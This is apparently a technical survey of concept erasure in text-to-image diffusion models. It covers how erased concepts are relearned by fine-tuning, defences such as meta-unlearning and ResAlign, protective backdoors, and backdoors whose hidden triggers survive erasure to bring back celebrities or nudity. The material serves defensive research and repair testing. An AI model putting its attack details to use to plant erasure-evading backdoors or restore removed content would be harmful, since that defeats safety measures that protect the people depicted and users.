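Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested how easily a user could deliberately restore an erased concept. (They are not the Liu and Zhang who developed TokenScanner.) They erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion v1.4, then tried to recover each one in two ways. The first was to run DreamBooth for 500 steps on pictures of the object. The second was to run ESD in reverse for about 200 steps, adding the concept's direction instead of subtracting it. They then used a classifier to check whether the object appeared in the model's pictures.

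| Object recognised | Erased with ESD | Erased with UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0% | 58.3% |
| After reversed ESD | 76.7% | 48.8% |

In a timing test on a consumer graphics card, DreamBooth took about four minutes and reversed ESD took about six. Five artists' styles also came back, with average similarity scores at or above those of the original model.

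Liu and Zhang conclude that ESD and UCE suppress a concept without removing it. The DreamBooth result doesn't prove this, because DreamBooth can also teach a model something it never knew. A fair test would compare how quickly the model relearns a church with how quickly it learns an unfamiliar object.

The reversed-ESD result has a different problem. As written, the formula seems to take the concept's direction from the original model. The direction is unlikely to come from the ESD-erased model, where it should point away from the concept. If the attack does use the original model, the attacker already has a model that can draw the object.

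Either way, a handful of pictures and a few minutes of fine-tuning can restore an erased concept, even one erased with UCE, which had held up well against unrelated training.

### Making relearning harder

In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) add a second goal to an existing erasure method. While erasing the concept, the defender repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on forbidden pictures, then adjusts the starting weights so that the attack works badly. The added loss is

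L_meta = −L(θ′; F) − ζ·[L(θ′; R) − L(θ; R)]

L is the usual diffusion loss, θ the current weights and θ′ the weights after the simulated attack. F is a set of forbidden pictures, R a set of pictures the model should still be able to draw, and ζ a weighting factor. The first term rewards a model that still draws the forbidden concept badly after the attack. The bracketed term rewards a model in which the attack also damages related concepts, so that retraining it on nudity spoils its ability to draw women.

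For an attack of one small step of size τ, the loss is approximately

−L(θ; F) + τ‖g_F‖² + τζ·(g_F · g_R)

where g_F and g_R are the gradients for the two sets of pictures. Making g_F small slows the start of relearning. Making g_F · g_R negative sets the two kinds of picture against each other. If g_F is (1, 0) and g_R is (−0.5, 0.9), an attacker's step of 0.1 lowers the loss on forbidden pictures by 0.1 and raises the loss on the others by 0.05.

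Gao and colleagues applied this to several erasure methods, including RECE, which repeats UCE's edit on other word vectors that still produce the concept. They then fine-tuned each model for 300 steps on either harmless or harmful pictures and measured how often it produced nudity. The original Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced nudity for 97.2% of test prompts.

| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After harmless pictures | After harmful pictures |
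|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.3% | 14.8% | 34.5% |
| ESD-u + meta-unlearning | 0% | 4.2% | 26.1% |
| SDD | 1.4% | 18.3% | 54.2% |
| SDD + meta-unlearning | 0% | 7.8% | 48.6% |
| UCE | 16.9% | 26.8% | 36.6% |
| UCE + meta-unlearning | 1.4% | 4.2% | 25.4% |
| RECE | 4.9% | 7.8% | 22.5% |
| RECE + meta-unlearning | 4.2% | 5.6% | 13.4% |

Meta-unlearning held up well when the model was fine-tuned on harmless pictures, but it only slowed relearning from harmful ones. Part of its advantage comes from erasing more thoroughly before fine-tuning. RECE gives the cleanest comparison because the versions with and without meta-unlearning started at nearly the same score.

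The damage triggered by harmful fine-tuning also seems to fade with further training, so an attacker who continues may repair it. In Gao and colleagues' test, a prompt for a woman produced a picture with no human features after one step of harmful fine-tuning. Over the next eleven steps, the model recovered some of its ability to draw women, though the quality stayed low.

### Rehearsing ordinary fine-tuning

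Meta-unlearning rehearses an attack, but most people who fine-tune a model aren't attacking it. ResAlign rehearses their kind of training instead. Its developers, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, are a different team from those behind SET and NDDL. Their objective is

L_harm(θ) + α·R(θ) + β·[L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ)]

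L_harm is low when the model draws harmful content badly. R keeps the model's other noise predictions close to those of the original model. The bracketed term measures how much of the ability to draw harmful content returns when fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to θ_FT.

To reduce that last term, the defender has to know how a change in the starting weights affects the weights after fine-tuning. Tracing this through every training step would take too much memory. Li and colleagues use the fact that fine-tuning rarely moves far from its starting point, and treat its result as the solution to a single problem:

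θ_FT = the θ′ that minimises L_FT(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

This is known as a Moreau envelope. The first part fits the user's pictures and the second penalises distance from the starting weights. With γ = 1, as in the experiments, the gradient x that the defender needs satisfies

(H + I)·x = b

where b is the gradient of L_harm at θ_FT, and H is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss there.

Suppose a model has a single weight, with H = 0.5 and b = 1. The exact answer is x = 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Moving the starting weight by 1 therefore moves the final weight by only two-thirds, because training on the user's pictures pulls it back. With the number of weights in a real model, the equation can't be solved directly, so ResAlign starts from x = 0 and repeats x ← b − Hx five times. In the example, this gives 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875. The repetition converges only if the curvature is below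 1, and Li and colleagues report that it converged quickly in practice.

For each rehearsal, ResAlign also randomly chooses the pictures, learning rate, optimiser and number of steps, and uses either full fine-tuning or LoRA. The whole procedure takes about an hour on one A100 graphics card.

The table gives the share of sexual-content test prompts that produced inappropriate pictures, before and after 200 steps of fine-tuning on two harmless datasets. The original model's rate was 36.0%. AdvUnlearn erases a concept by training against prompts designed to bring it back. LCFDSD, from *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* by Pan, Gao and colleagues, tries to separate harmful from harmless pictures inside the model so that the ability to produce harmful ones is harder to recover.

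| Method | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 16.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 18.3 |
| LCFDSD (NG version) | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% | 47.2 |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 18.2 |

ResAlign's erasure lasted much better than the others', without LCFDSD's loss of image quality. It also remained effective under four personalisation methods, including DreamBooth and LoRA, with rates of 0.5% or less. The models still learned the new subjects about as well as the original did. On SDXL, a larger model, the rate rose from 3.3% to at most 5.9%.

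Most of the benefit came from varying the fine-tuning rehearsals. On DreamBench++, adding the new term reduced the rate only from 22.7% to 18.3% when every rehearsal was alike. Varying the pictures reduced it to 3.2%, and varying the training settings as well reduced it to 1.9%. A defender who rehearses only one kind of fine-tuning should therefore expect little protection against others.

When Li and colleagues mixed harmful pictures into the fine-tuning data, every model got worse, though ResAlign worsened the least. They think perfect resistance may be impossible, because an attacker can always treat the erased content as something new to learn. The comparison leaves out meta-unlearning, so it doesn't show whether ResAlign or meta-unlearning would resist an attacker better.

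### Blocking directions near the erased concept

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, add a short hardening stage to a model from which someone has already erased a concept. The defender chooses concepts that look like the erased one but should stay, such as ping-pong balls and pearls if the erased concept is a golf ball. The method has two phases:

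1. The model runs on prompts for the similar concepts while the program records the inputs r to each layer. It finds the main directions of those inputs, enough to cover a share γ of their total variation, and builds a matrix P that projects onto them.
2. The defender trains the model for another 100 steps. Before each update, the program replaces the gradient g with g − gP, which removes the part along those directions.

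If a layer has weights w = (2, 1) and a ping-pong ball gives it the input r = (0.8, 0.6), its output is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2.

1. P has rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36).
2. For a gradient g = (1, 0.5), gP is (0.88, 0.66).
3. Subtracting it leaves (0.12, −0.16), which is at right angles to r.
4. A step of size 1 changes w to (1.88, 1.16), and the output for the ping-pong ball is still 2.2.

Suppose a golf ball gives a similar input, (0.6, 0.8). With the projection, its output moves from 2 to 2.056, whereas otherwise w would have become (1, 0.5) and the output would have fallen to 1. Blocking the ping-pong ball's direction therefore also blocks most changes that affect golf balls.

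In the published algorithm, the projection applies only to the defender's own 100 steps. It would be a strong defence if it applied to the later user's training, but once the model is public, an ordinary fine-tuning program will make the full update of (1, 0.5). The paper states that hardening guarantees later training can't undo the erasure. The mathematics guarantees only that hardening itself leaves the similar concepts alone.

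Hardening did help in some tests. Aladawi and colleagues fine-tuned each model in ten stages, on subjects less and less like the erased one, and recorded the stage at which the concept came back. They counted the concept as having returned when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of pictures and its CLIP score was close to the original model's. The results below are for ESD-u.

| | No hardening | Projected gradients | Meta-unlearning |
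|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style returns | Stage 6 | Never | Stage 7 |
| Highest recognition rate, Van Gogh | 71.4% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Golf balls return | Stage 1 | Stage 4 | Never |
| Highest recognition rate, golf balls | 75.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| Hardening time | – | 6 minutes | 2 hours |

The "never" for Van Gogh is marginal, since 28.6% is just under the threshold. With ESD-x, golf balls came back at stage 4 with or without hardening. Hardening also did not help where the initial erasure had failed, as with UCE, which left golf balls recognisable in 80% of pictures. Liu and Zhang found a similar figure (68.5%).

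The choice of similar concepts mattered. When Aladawi and colleagues used tennis balls and footballs, which are related to golf balls but look different, the golf ball returned at stage 2.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the projection. For ESD, the hardening stage continues the original erasure training, so it might help simply by erasing more thoroughly. Running the same 100 steps without the projection would settle the question, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

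### Who has to cooperate?

Developers apply meta-unlearning, ResAlign and projected gradients before they publish the model, so these methods don't require later users to do anything. But they can't stop a user who has the weights from training for longer or on more harmful pictures.

Projecting the later user's gradients would give firmer protection, but the user would have to run the projection. An honest user might agree to, but a malicious one would skip it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could enforce it, because the training runs on its own computers.

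### A backdoor that protects a person's face

Erasing a celebrity's name from a model doesn't stop someone from teaching it the same face again from a few photographs, and a private person's face was probably never in the model to erase. In *PersGuard*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) try to prevent such malicious personalisation with a backdoor. The model's publisher plants the backdoor at the request of the person it protects or a government agency. If someone later runs DreamBooth on that person's photographs, the model draws Superman instead of the person.

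The trigger is the phrase that DreamBooth users commonly attach to a new subject, such as "sks person". Three losses train the model:

L_behaviour = ‖ε_θ(zₜ, t, c_id) − ε̂(zₜ, t, c_target)‖²

L_prior = ‖ε_θ(zₜ, t, c_class) − ε̂(zₜ, t, c_class)‖²

L_retention = ‖ε_θ(zₜ, t, c_train) − ε‖²

Here ε_θ is the model in training and ε̂ is a frozen clean copy. The behaviour loss makes prompts containing "sks person" (c_id) produce what a clean model would generate for "Superman" (c_target). The prior loss keeps ordinary prompts for a person (c_class) working normally. The retention loss uses the protected photographs and the caption a DreamBooth user would probably give them (c_train). The total loss is L_behaviour + 0.5·L_prior + 0.1·L_retention.

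The retention loss lets the backdoor survive personalisation by teaching the model in advance what the malicious user will later teach it. When that user starts training, the error is already low, so the weights hardly change and the backdoor stays. Photographs of anyone else produce a larger error, so the weights change more, which overwrites the backdoor.

Liu and colleagues used DINO, an image-recognition model, to measure how closely the personalised pictures resembled the real subject. Its similarity score approaches 1 for near-identical pictures. In an ablation test, the score for a protected subject was 0.94 without the retention loss and 0.77 with it. In the main comparison, the score for protected subjects fell from 0.84 with a normal model to 0.30, while the score for unprotected subjects of the same class stayed at about 0.78. A version that stamps a warning sign on the picture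 was less selective, because it also reduced the score for unprotected subjects, from 0.74 to 0.54.

One model protected five faces at once. Their similarity scores fell from 0.75–0.91 to 0.51–0.55, and the pictures closely matched the Superman images.

The protection depends heavily on guessing what the malicious user will do, so Liu and colleagues also trained a version with ten identifiers and five captions to cover more possibilities.

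| What the protector failed to predict | Basic version | Varied version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| The user's wording | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| The user's photographs | 0.88 | 0.56 |

Protection was also weak against textual inversion, which does not change the denoiser's weights: the score fell only from 0.79 to 0.66. The simulated users trained for 50 steps, a tenth as many as in the DreamBooth training in *Erased or Dormant?*, and a determined user could train for longer.

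The retention loss may also create a privacy risk, because it trains the model on the protected photographs. The right caption might produce something like the person's face before anyone has personalised the model. The loss has a small weight, but the effect would be worth checking.

### When removing backdoors removes protection

PersGuard's protection looks like an attack to someone repairing a checkpoint, because a hidden phrase makes the model generate Superman in place of a person. SKD-CAG, for example, could train the model to ignore that phrase. A downstream user who removes every backdoor they can find would probably remove this one too, perhaps without knowing that it protected anybody.

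Liu and colleagues didn't test this and leave resistance to detection and removal for future work. They recommend that companies disclose how they use protective backdoors. A public list of protected phrases would help honest users leave them in place, but a malicious user could also learn from it exactly what to erase. That user could more easily start from a model without the protection.

### Does an erased trigger come back?

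These studies tested erased concepts, so their recovery rates may not apply to backdoor triggers. None of them erased a trigger and then fine-tuned the model to see whether the trigger worked again.

Erased triggers may return less readily than erased celebrities. Portraits of other celebrities have much in common with portraits of the erased ones, but ordinary training data contains neither an invisible character nor the attacker's patch. BadT2I's patch backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that such training barely changes the weights involved and might also leave a repair to them intact.

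Personalisation that happens to use the trigger could help the defender. Liu and colleagues adapted BadT2I, EvilEdit and the personalisation attack by Huang and colleagues to protect subjects, using the DreamBooth identifier as the trigger. These backdoors mostly faded within 50 steps because the user paired the trigger with correct pictures. Zhai and colleagues saw the same effect when they put the trigger into their training captions.

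Other repairs look less secure. SKD-CAG retrains the denoiser in many small steps, as ESD does, and ESD was among the least stable methods in *Unstable Unlearning*. If a trigger turned dogs into cats, later fine-tuning on cats might strengthen what remains of the link. ReFACT leaves a denoiser backdoor in place, so fine-tuning the text encoder might make the trigger work again.

Further repairs could also undo earlier ones. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed individual training photographs from a face-generating model, one at a time. After 300 removals with EraseDiff, 53.9% of the photographs that were at first successfully removed had reappeared, although nobody had used them again. With SISS, a method designed for single images, 7.9% had reappeared.

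The photographs that returned tended to have a slightly altered version that the model could still denoise well. Kim and colleagues therefore search for the most recoverable version at each step and erase that instead, which lowered the figure to 3.1%. Triggers also have close neighbours, which are words with similar vectors. A defender who removes several triggers in turn could include those neighbours in each repair, and should check that the triggers removed earlier still have no effect.

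## Can a hidden trigger bring back a concept that was erased?

Someone who erases a celebrity's face from a downloaded model may not know that an attacker has tied that face to a secret trigger. They test the celebrity's name, get pictures of other people, and release the model as safe. Braun and colleagues call a link that survives erasure an erasure evasion backdoor. In their experiments, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, the trigger brought erased celebrities back in up to 82.5% of pictures.

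A defender who erases a concept is removing the backdoor's target and has no reason to think a trigger exists, whereas most backdoor research assumes a defender who wants to remove the trigger.

### Backdoors at four depths

Braun and colleagues planted backdoors at four depths in Stable Diffusion v1.4. One came from mislabelled training pictures, which an attacker could publish on the web without access to the model. The other three changed the text encoder, the cross-attention matrices or layers throughout the denoiser. The team then applied six erasure methods to the poisoned models, as a well-meaning third party might.

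The main test erased ten celebrities, one at a time. For each, the model generated 250 pictures from prompts containing the name and 250 from prompts with the trigger, a random string of letters, in place of the name. A classifier that can recognise 2,300 celebrities identified the faces. It recognised the named person in 92.0% of the original model's pictures.

The deepest backdoor was hard to notice beforehand. The classifier recognised other celebrities in 91.6% of pictures whether or not the model had the backdoor, and the backdoor raised FID only from 39.8 to 40.0.

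### Erasure methods that search for other routes

ESD and UCE erase a concept under the name the defender supplies. Three of the other methods also search for other ways to make the model generate the concept, as someone trying to get around the erasure would.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built RECE on top of UCE. After each UCE edit, RECE looks for a word vector c′ that does in the edited model what the concept's vector c did in the original. It minimises

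Σ ‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

where the sum covers the key and value matrices of cross-attention. A formula gives the answer directly. RECE then erases c′ as well and repeats the search.

Suppose W_old leaves every vector unchanged and the concept is (1, 0). A UCE edit with a small penalty on changing the matrix, weighted at 0.1, shrinks the concept's output to about (0.09, 0). The vector (11, 0) would then restore the full effect, so RECE has to erase it too. The λ term keeps the restoring vector c′ short, because erasing vectors of unrestricted length badly damaged unrelated pictures.

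Gong and colleagues tested the result on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. The whole edit took about three seconds.

*Receler* (2023) inserts small add-on networks into the denoiser. It is by Huang, Chang and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied personalisation attacks. The method alternates between searching for vectors that still produce the concept and training the add-ons to block them. It also confines the erasure to places where attention to the concept is high. The add-ons can't be merged into the model's weights, so a user who has the files could presumably leave them out.

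In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined a similar search with ESD's training objective to make AdvUnlearn. (They are not the team behind the grammatical trigger.) A second loss keeps the model's responses to 243 harmless prompts close to the original model's. The table shows why they chose to train the text encoder. In it, "attack success" means that an automated search found a reworded prompt that brought nudity back, with no backdoor involved.

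| Version | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD with search | Denoiser | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

ESD resisted the search best when it trained the text encoder, but this badly damaged image quality. AdvUnlearn was somewhat less resistant but kept FID close to the original model's.

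MACE, the sixth method, does not use such a search. The text encoder mixes information between words, so MACE first removes traces of the concept from the words around its name. It then trains a LoRA adapter to suppress attention to the concept in the parts of sample pictures where it appears. When erasing several concepts, it finally merges their adapters using a calculation that limits interference between them.

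### Which backdoors survived

The table shows how often the trigger still produced the celebrity, depending on where the backdoor was.

| Erasure method | Part it changes | Backdoor in text encoder | Backdoor in cross-attention | Backdoor throughout denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.0% | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 0.0% | 68.9% | 82.5% |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention | 0.0% | 15.6% | 55.0% |
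| MACE | Cross-attention | 9.9% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| RECE | Cross-attention | 0.2% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Receler | Add-ons in denoiser | 0.1% | 0.1% | 19.0% |

With AdvUnlearn, which changes the text encoder, the backdoor there survived in 44.1% of pictures and the one spread through the denoiser in 57.1%.

UCE hardly affected two of the three backdoors. On those two models, the celebrity's name produced the right face in only 0.5% and 2.1% of pictures, so anyone who tested the name alone would have concluded that the erasure had worked.

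UCE and AdvUnlearn each removed few or only about half of the links stored in the part of the model it edits. Yet UCE almost completely disabled the links in the text encoder, which it does not edit.

When the backdoor is in the text encoder, the trigger and the celebrity's name reach the denoiser as nearly the same vector, say (1, 0), so training the denoiser to ignore that vector disables both. When the backdoor is in cross-attention, the name arrives as, say, (1, 0) and the trigger as (0, 1), and the poisoned matrices turn both into the same keys and values. UCE changes the keys and values for (1, 0), but its objective doesn't require changing those for (0, 1), so the trigger can still bring the celebrity back.

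RECE, which edits the same matrices as UCE, removed the cross-attention backdoor completely. It searches for any vector that produces the celebrity's old keys and values, as the trigger's vector does. The search failed against the deepest backdoor, probably because other layers had also learned to respond to the trigger, so the trigger's keys and values no longer had to resemble the celebrity's.

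MACE is also an exception, and the reason is less clear. Braun and colleagues ran it with the reference values its developers supply for protecting other concepts. If those values came from a clean Stable Diffusion v1.4, using them may have moved the poisoned matrices back towards their clean state. A defender whose model differs from v1.4 might not benefit in the same way.

### Blocked or removed?

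A trigger that stops working after erasure may still be in the model. UCE doesn't edit the text encoder, so a poisoned encoder still encodes the trigger as the celebrity's name. If later fine-tuning teaches the denoiser that name again, the trigger should start working again. No experiment here tests this, but *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) reports something similar in image classifiers. Editing the late layers stopped a backdoor but left the trigger in earlier layers. A few steps of training on poisoned data then brought the backdoor back, and one step was enough when the edit was to the second-to-last layer.

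AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the denoiser should still be able to generate the erased concept. Zhang and colleagues' own tests support this. When an attacker learned a new word vector from pictures of the erased concept, the model produced nudity 39.4% of the time and parachutes 48%. A backdoor in the denoiser could likewise produce the concept without the prompt naming it.

An erased concept can return without a trigger or an unusual prompt. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a prompt that looks safe in one test may produce the erased concept when generation starts from different noise. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues say it is unclear how thoroughly existing methods remove a concept.

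### Objects, explicit content and newer models

Braun and colleagues repeated the test on objects from CIFAR-10's ten classes. The deepest backdoor brought back the erased object 71.6% of the time on average and 94.4% in the worst case.

The training-data backdoor reached 92.7% on objects and 80.2% on celebrities in its best cases, so an attacker doesn't need access to the weights. Ordinary training probably spreads the link through much of the denoiser, as the deepest attack is designed to do. But this backdoor was less consistent and largely failed against AdvUnlearn.

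In further tests with celebrities on Stable Diffusion v2.1, the deepest backdoor survived ESD in 71.3% of pictures and RECE in 91.2%. The training-data backdoor survived ESD in 10.0% and RECE in 75.1%.

For explicit content, they added the trigger to 931 prompts that tended to produce sexual pictures, then counted the exposed body parts in the results. In the worst case, the count was 16 times that of a clean model after the same erasure. A low starting count can make such multiples look dramatic. The cross-attention backdoor was unusually effective against UCE in this test.

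FLUX has a transformer denoiser, and the results there followed the same order of depth:

| FLUX model | Detections after ESD | Detections after UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 275 | 245 |
| Backdoor in text encoder | 287 | 252 |
| Backdoor in cross-attention | 377 | 354 |
| Backdoor throughout denoiser | 761 | 702 |

The deepest backdoor nearly tripled the number of detections in both columns. One picture can contain several detections, so this doesn't mean that three times as many pictures were explicit. ESD and UCE erase less thoroughly on FLUX even without a backdoor. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the clean models had 197 detections after ESD and 83 after UCE.

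Braun and colleagues chose ESD and UCE for FLUX because they were the easiest to adapt. The backdoor tests didn't include two other erasure methods. *GEM* (2026), by the same research group, describes one made for models like FLUX, which trains on several consecutive generation steps at once. Li and colleagues (2026) describe the other in *AEGIS* and report that it resists attacks better without the usual loss of image quality.

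### What resistance costs

Receler stopped the deepest backdoor more often than any other method in the main test, but it also damaged pictures of other celebrities. The damage was much worse when Braun and colleagues erased five celebrities from one model. The table's middle columns show how often the classifier recognised celebrities who were not meant to be erased from a clean model. The last column averages three of the five backdoors planted in a single model, leaving out two that barely worked even before erasure.

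| Erasure method | Others recognised, one erased | Others recognised, five erased | Trigger success, five erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 91.6% | 87.2% |
| UCE | 91.4% | 90.0% | 56.8% |
| ESD-x | 81.7% | 76.8% | 44.0% |
| MACE | 91.3% | 90.4% | 11.9% |
| RECE | 70.9% | 20.0% | 53.3% |
| Receler | 67.4% | 16.4% | 16.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 91.7% | 33.6% | 21.4% |

After erasure with RECE, Receler or AdvUnlearn, the model could no longer draw most of the celebrities it was supposed to keep. With RECE, more than half of the pictures generated with the trigger still showed the erased person.

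MACE had the best result in both of the last two columns, which casts some doubt on the idea that a model must lose ability to gain resistance. But its success depended heavily on the backdoor. After MACE, the three triggers worked 0.4%, 5.2% and 30.0% of the time, compared with 49.2% in the main test. One model with three working backdoors is too small a sample to recommend MACE.

Braun and colleagues also used weaker settings for two of the methods. They trained Receler for 100 steps instead of its usual 1,000, because that was enough to erase the name while sparing other pictures. For AdvUnlearn, they used a faster version that is weaker against reworded prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 28.9% of attacks succeeded against the faster version, compared with 21.1% against the slower one. Longer runs might suppress more triggers, but would probably do more damage to other pictures.

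A defender has a practical reason to stop early, because further erasure does more damage. Braun and colleagues tracked the erasure of three celebrities. After about 30 steps, Receler had fully erased the name, but the trigger still worked about half the time. Continuing weakened the trigger but reduced recognition of other celebrities to below 80%.

Planting three triggers for the same celebrity made removal even harder for Receler. After erasure, each trigger still worked between 39% and 54% of the time, compared with 19.0% for a single trigger. Braun and colleagues suspect that Receler's search more easily finds strong links between a trigger and the celebrity, and each of the three links was probably weaker.

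### Spotting a poisoned model

Poisoning sometimes makes erasure less effective. On the models with three triggers, the celebrity's name still produced the right face in 44.1% of pictures after RECE and 39.4% after MACE, compared with 0.1% and 1.9% on clean models. When a concept still appears this often after erasure, a defender has reason to look for a backdoor. With a single trigger, the figures were 8.8% and 7.4%, which a defender could easily attribute to imperfect erasure.

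Braun and colleagues also compared the weights of poisoned models with those of a clean model. The cross-attention backdoor was easy to spot because it rewrites a few matrices in one calculation. The text-encoder backdoor and the deepest one were harder to spot because they change the weights gradually. The comparison therefore works best on a backdoor that RECE, MACE and Receler could already remove, and less well on the one that survived most often under every method.

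Monitoring attention looks more promising for the deepest backdoor. A version of T2IShield separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 90% in the celebrity test. This result may not carry over to targets such as a patch or a single object, which T2IShield often misses.

Another suggestion is to use these backdoors to test erasure methods. A developer plants a known trigger for a concept in a private copy of a model, erases the concept by name, and then tries the trigger. If the trigger still produces the concept, the erasure has blocked one route to it without removing it. The developer would need to plant backdoors at several depths, because MACE would pass every time with a backdoor in cross-attention but fail about half the time with one spread through the denoiser.

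They also suggest combining erasure methods, since an attacker can't know which ones a defender will use. Combining UCE and RECE wouldn't add much, because RECE already contains UCE. Pairing methods that edit different parts of the model makes more sense, but the damage to other pictures could add up.

### Would erasing the trigger work?

A defender who found the trigger could try erasing it along with the celebrity's name. Braun and colleagues didn't try this, and the other studies of trigger erasure used different backdoors, so it remains untested on this one.

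The closest comparison to the deepest erasure evasion backdoor is the DreamBooth backdoor that Wang and colleagues tested in *Backdoor Sentinel*, because an attacker trains both into the denoiser. UCE and ReFACT did little to weaken the DreamBooth backdoor, so a closed-form edit might also fail on the erasure evasion backdoor, even if it targeted the right trigger. Receler's search might do better if it started from the trigger instead of the celebrity's name.

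The self-teaching repair by Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues seems better suited, because it trains the denoiser directly and a random string adds no meaning that the user would miss. The erased model would learn from its own response to the prompt without the trigger. That response already leaves out the celebrity, so copying it shouldn't bring the face back.

The repair in *Backdoor Sentinel* needs more care because it relies on the pictures a clean reference model draws for the triggered prompt. If the prompt contains only the trigger and some harmless words, those pictures should be harmless. But if it also asks for nudity, as in Braun and colleagues' explicit-content test, an ordinary clean model may draw nudity, and the repair would then teach the repaired model to draw it again. To prevent this, the same concept would need to be erased from the reference model too.

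The order of the two repairs could matter too. Fine-tuning often brings back erased concepts, so doing the trigger repair last might restore the celebrity. Erasing the celebrity last avoids that problem but might disturb the trigger repair.

Finding the trigger may be slightly easier than usual, because the defender knows which concept to look for. They could run many candidate words through the erased model and use a face or nudity detector to flag any that bring the concept back. But a search of ordinary words would miss a trigger that is a random string of letters, and finding one trigger wouldn't reveal whether the attacker had planted others.

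## How should a repaired model be tested before it is shared?

Before sharing a repaired model, a defender has to show that the trigger and its close variants no longer produce the target, and that ordinary prompts work as well as before. A prompt containing the trigger should also produce the picture it would have produced without the trigger. Testers can easily overlook this last requirement, because any picture without the target looks like a success. UCE, for example, removed the Rickrolling targets but didn't restore the requested pictures.

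### Scoring the rest of the picture

*BackdoorDM* compares nine attacks and four defences across five kinds of target, and uses a multimodal language model to judge the pictures. Besides the attack success rate, it measures preservation, meaning how often the rest of the prompt's content survives when the trigger is present. The two scores rank these object-swapping attacks in opposite orders:

| Attack | Target appears | Other content preserved |
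|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| Textual inversion | 88.7% | 30% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.3% |

Rickrolling has the highest success rate of the three attacks, but users are more likely to notice it because its pictures reflect so little of their prompt. Although EvilEdit fails about four times in ten, its pictures usually look right apart from the swapped object, so it could be more dangerous for a company that generates thousands of training pictures without inspecting them.

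Testing a repair also requires both scores, attack success rate and preservation. If a repair cut Rickrolling's success rate to zero but left preservation at 5.5%, the model would still not follow the user's prompt. Preservation on triggered prompts should rise to about the level the same prompts reach without the trigger, so a tester has to measure that level too.

T2IShield's edit broke the model in every test, and the appendix to *BackdoorDM* reports its effect as drops from the starting scores. For EvilEdit, the 61.1-point drop in attack success would be a perfect repair if preservation had not also dropped by 85.3 points, to zero. Ranking defences only by the drop in attack success would therefore have put a broken model first.

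The appendix has no defence results for patches or styles, the two targets on which Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tested SKD-CAG. The benchmark therefore provides no comparison for their repair.

### Building the test

The most direct test compares pictures generated from the same prompt and starting noise. For each prompt, the tester generates three pictures: one from the repaired model with the trigger, one from the repaired model without it, and one from the unrepaired model without it. Comparing the first two shows what effect the trigger still has, and comparing the last two shows how the repair changed the model's response to ordinary prompts.

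Even a harmless extra word changes the picture a little, so the tester needs a control, such as a neutral word of similar length in the trigger's position. Suppose that pictures made with neutral words added have an average similarity of 0.89 to the originals. A similarity of 0.88 with the trigger would mean that it has about as much effect as any other word, while 0.75 would mean that it still has an unusual effect, even if the attacker's target never appears.

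If the trigger has its own meaning, as "beautiful dog" does, the tester has to write down what each picture should contain instead of using the prompt without the trigger as the reference.

Some triggered prompts can't test a repair because they wouldn't produce the target even on the unrepaired model. With EvilEdit's 61.1% success rate, this is true of about 39 in every 100. The tester should therefore run the unrepaired model first and keep the combinations of prompt and starting noise that produce the target. *BlackMirror* (2026), which describes a backdoor detector, handles a similar problem by using a vision-language model to check whether each triggered picture shows the attacker's effect. The model answers a question suited to the type of attack, such as whether one object has replaced another. The detector itself isn't given these details of the attack, but someone testing a repair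 usually knows the target and can ask the same kind of question.

Variants of the trigger need their own test set. For a word, these include misspellings, fragments, different positions in the prompt, and other words with similar vectors. For a trigger based on meaning, *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* provides a useful test, with 100 prompts of similar meaning that were written by GPT-5 and not used to plant the backdoor. It also measures how often prompts containing only part of that meaning set off the backdoor by accident. After a repair, the 100 prompts should no longer produce the target. Partial prompts that worked normally before should still produce similar-looking images, because a change would suggest that the repair had damaged the model's handling of ordinary meanings.

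The test variants should also differ from any used in the repair. The repair in *Backdoor Sentinel* trains the model on 100 expanded versions of one flagged prompt, so testing the model on the same 100 would mostly show that it had learned them.

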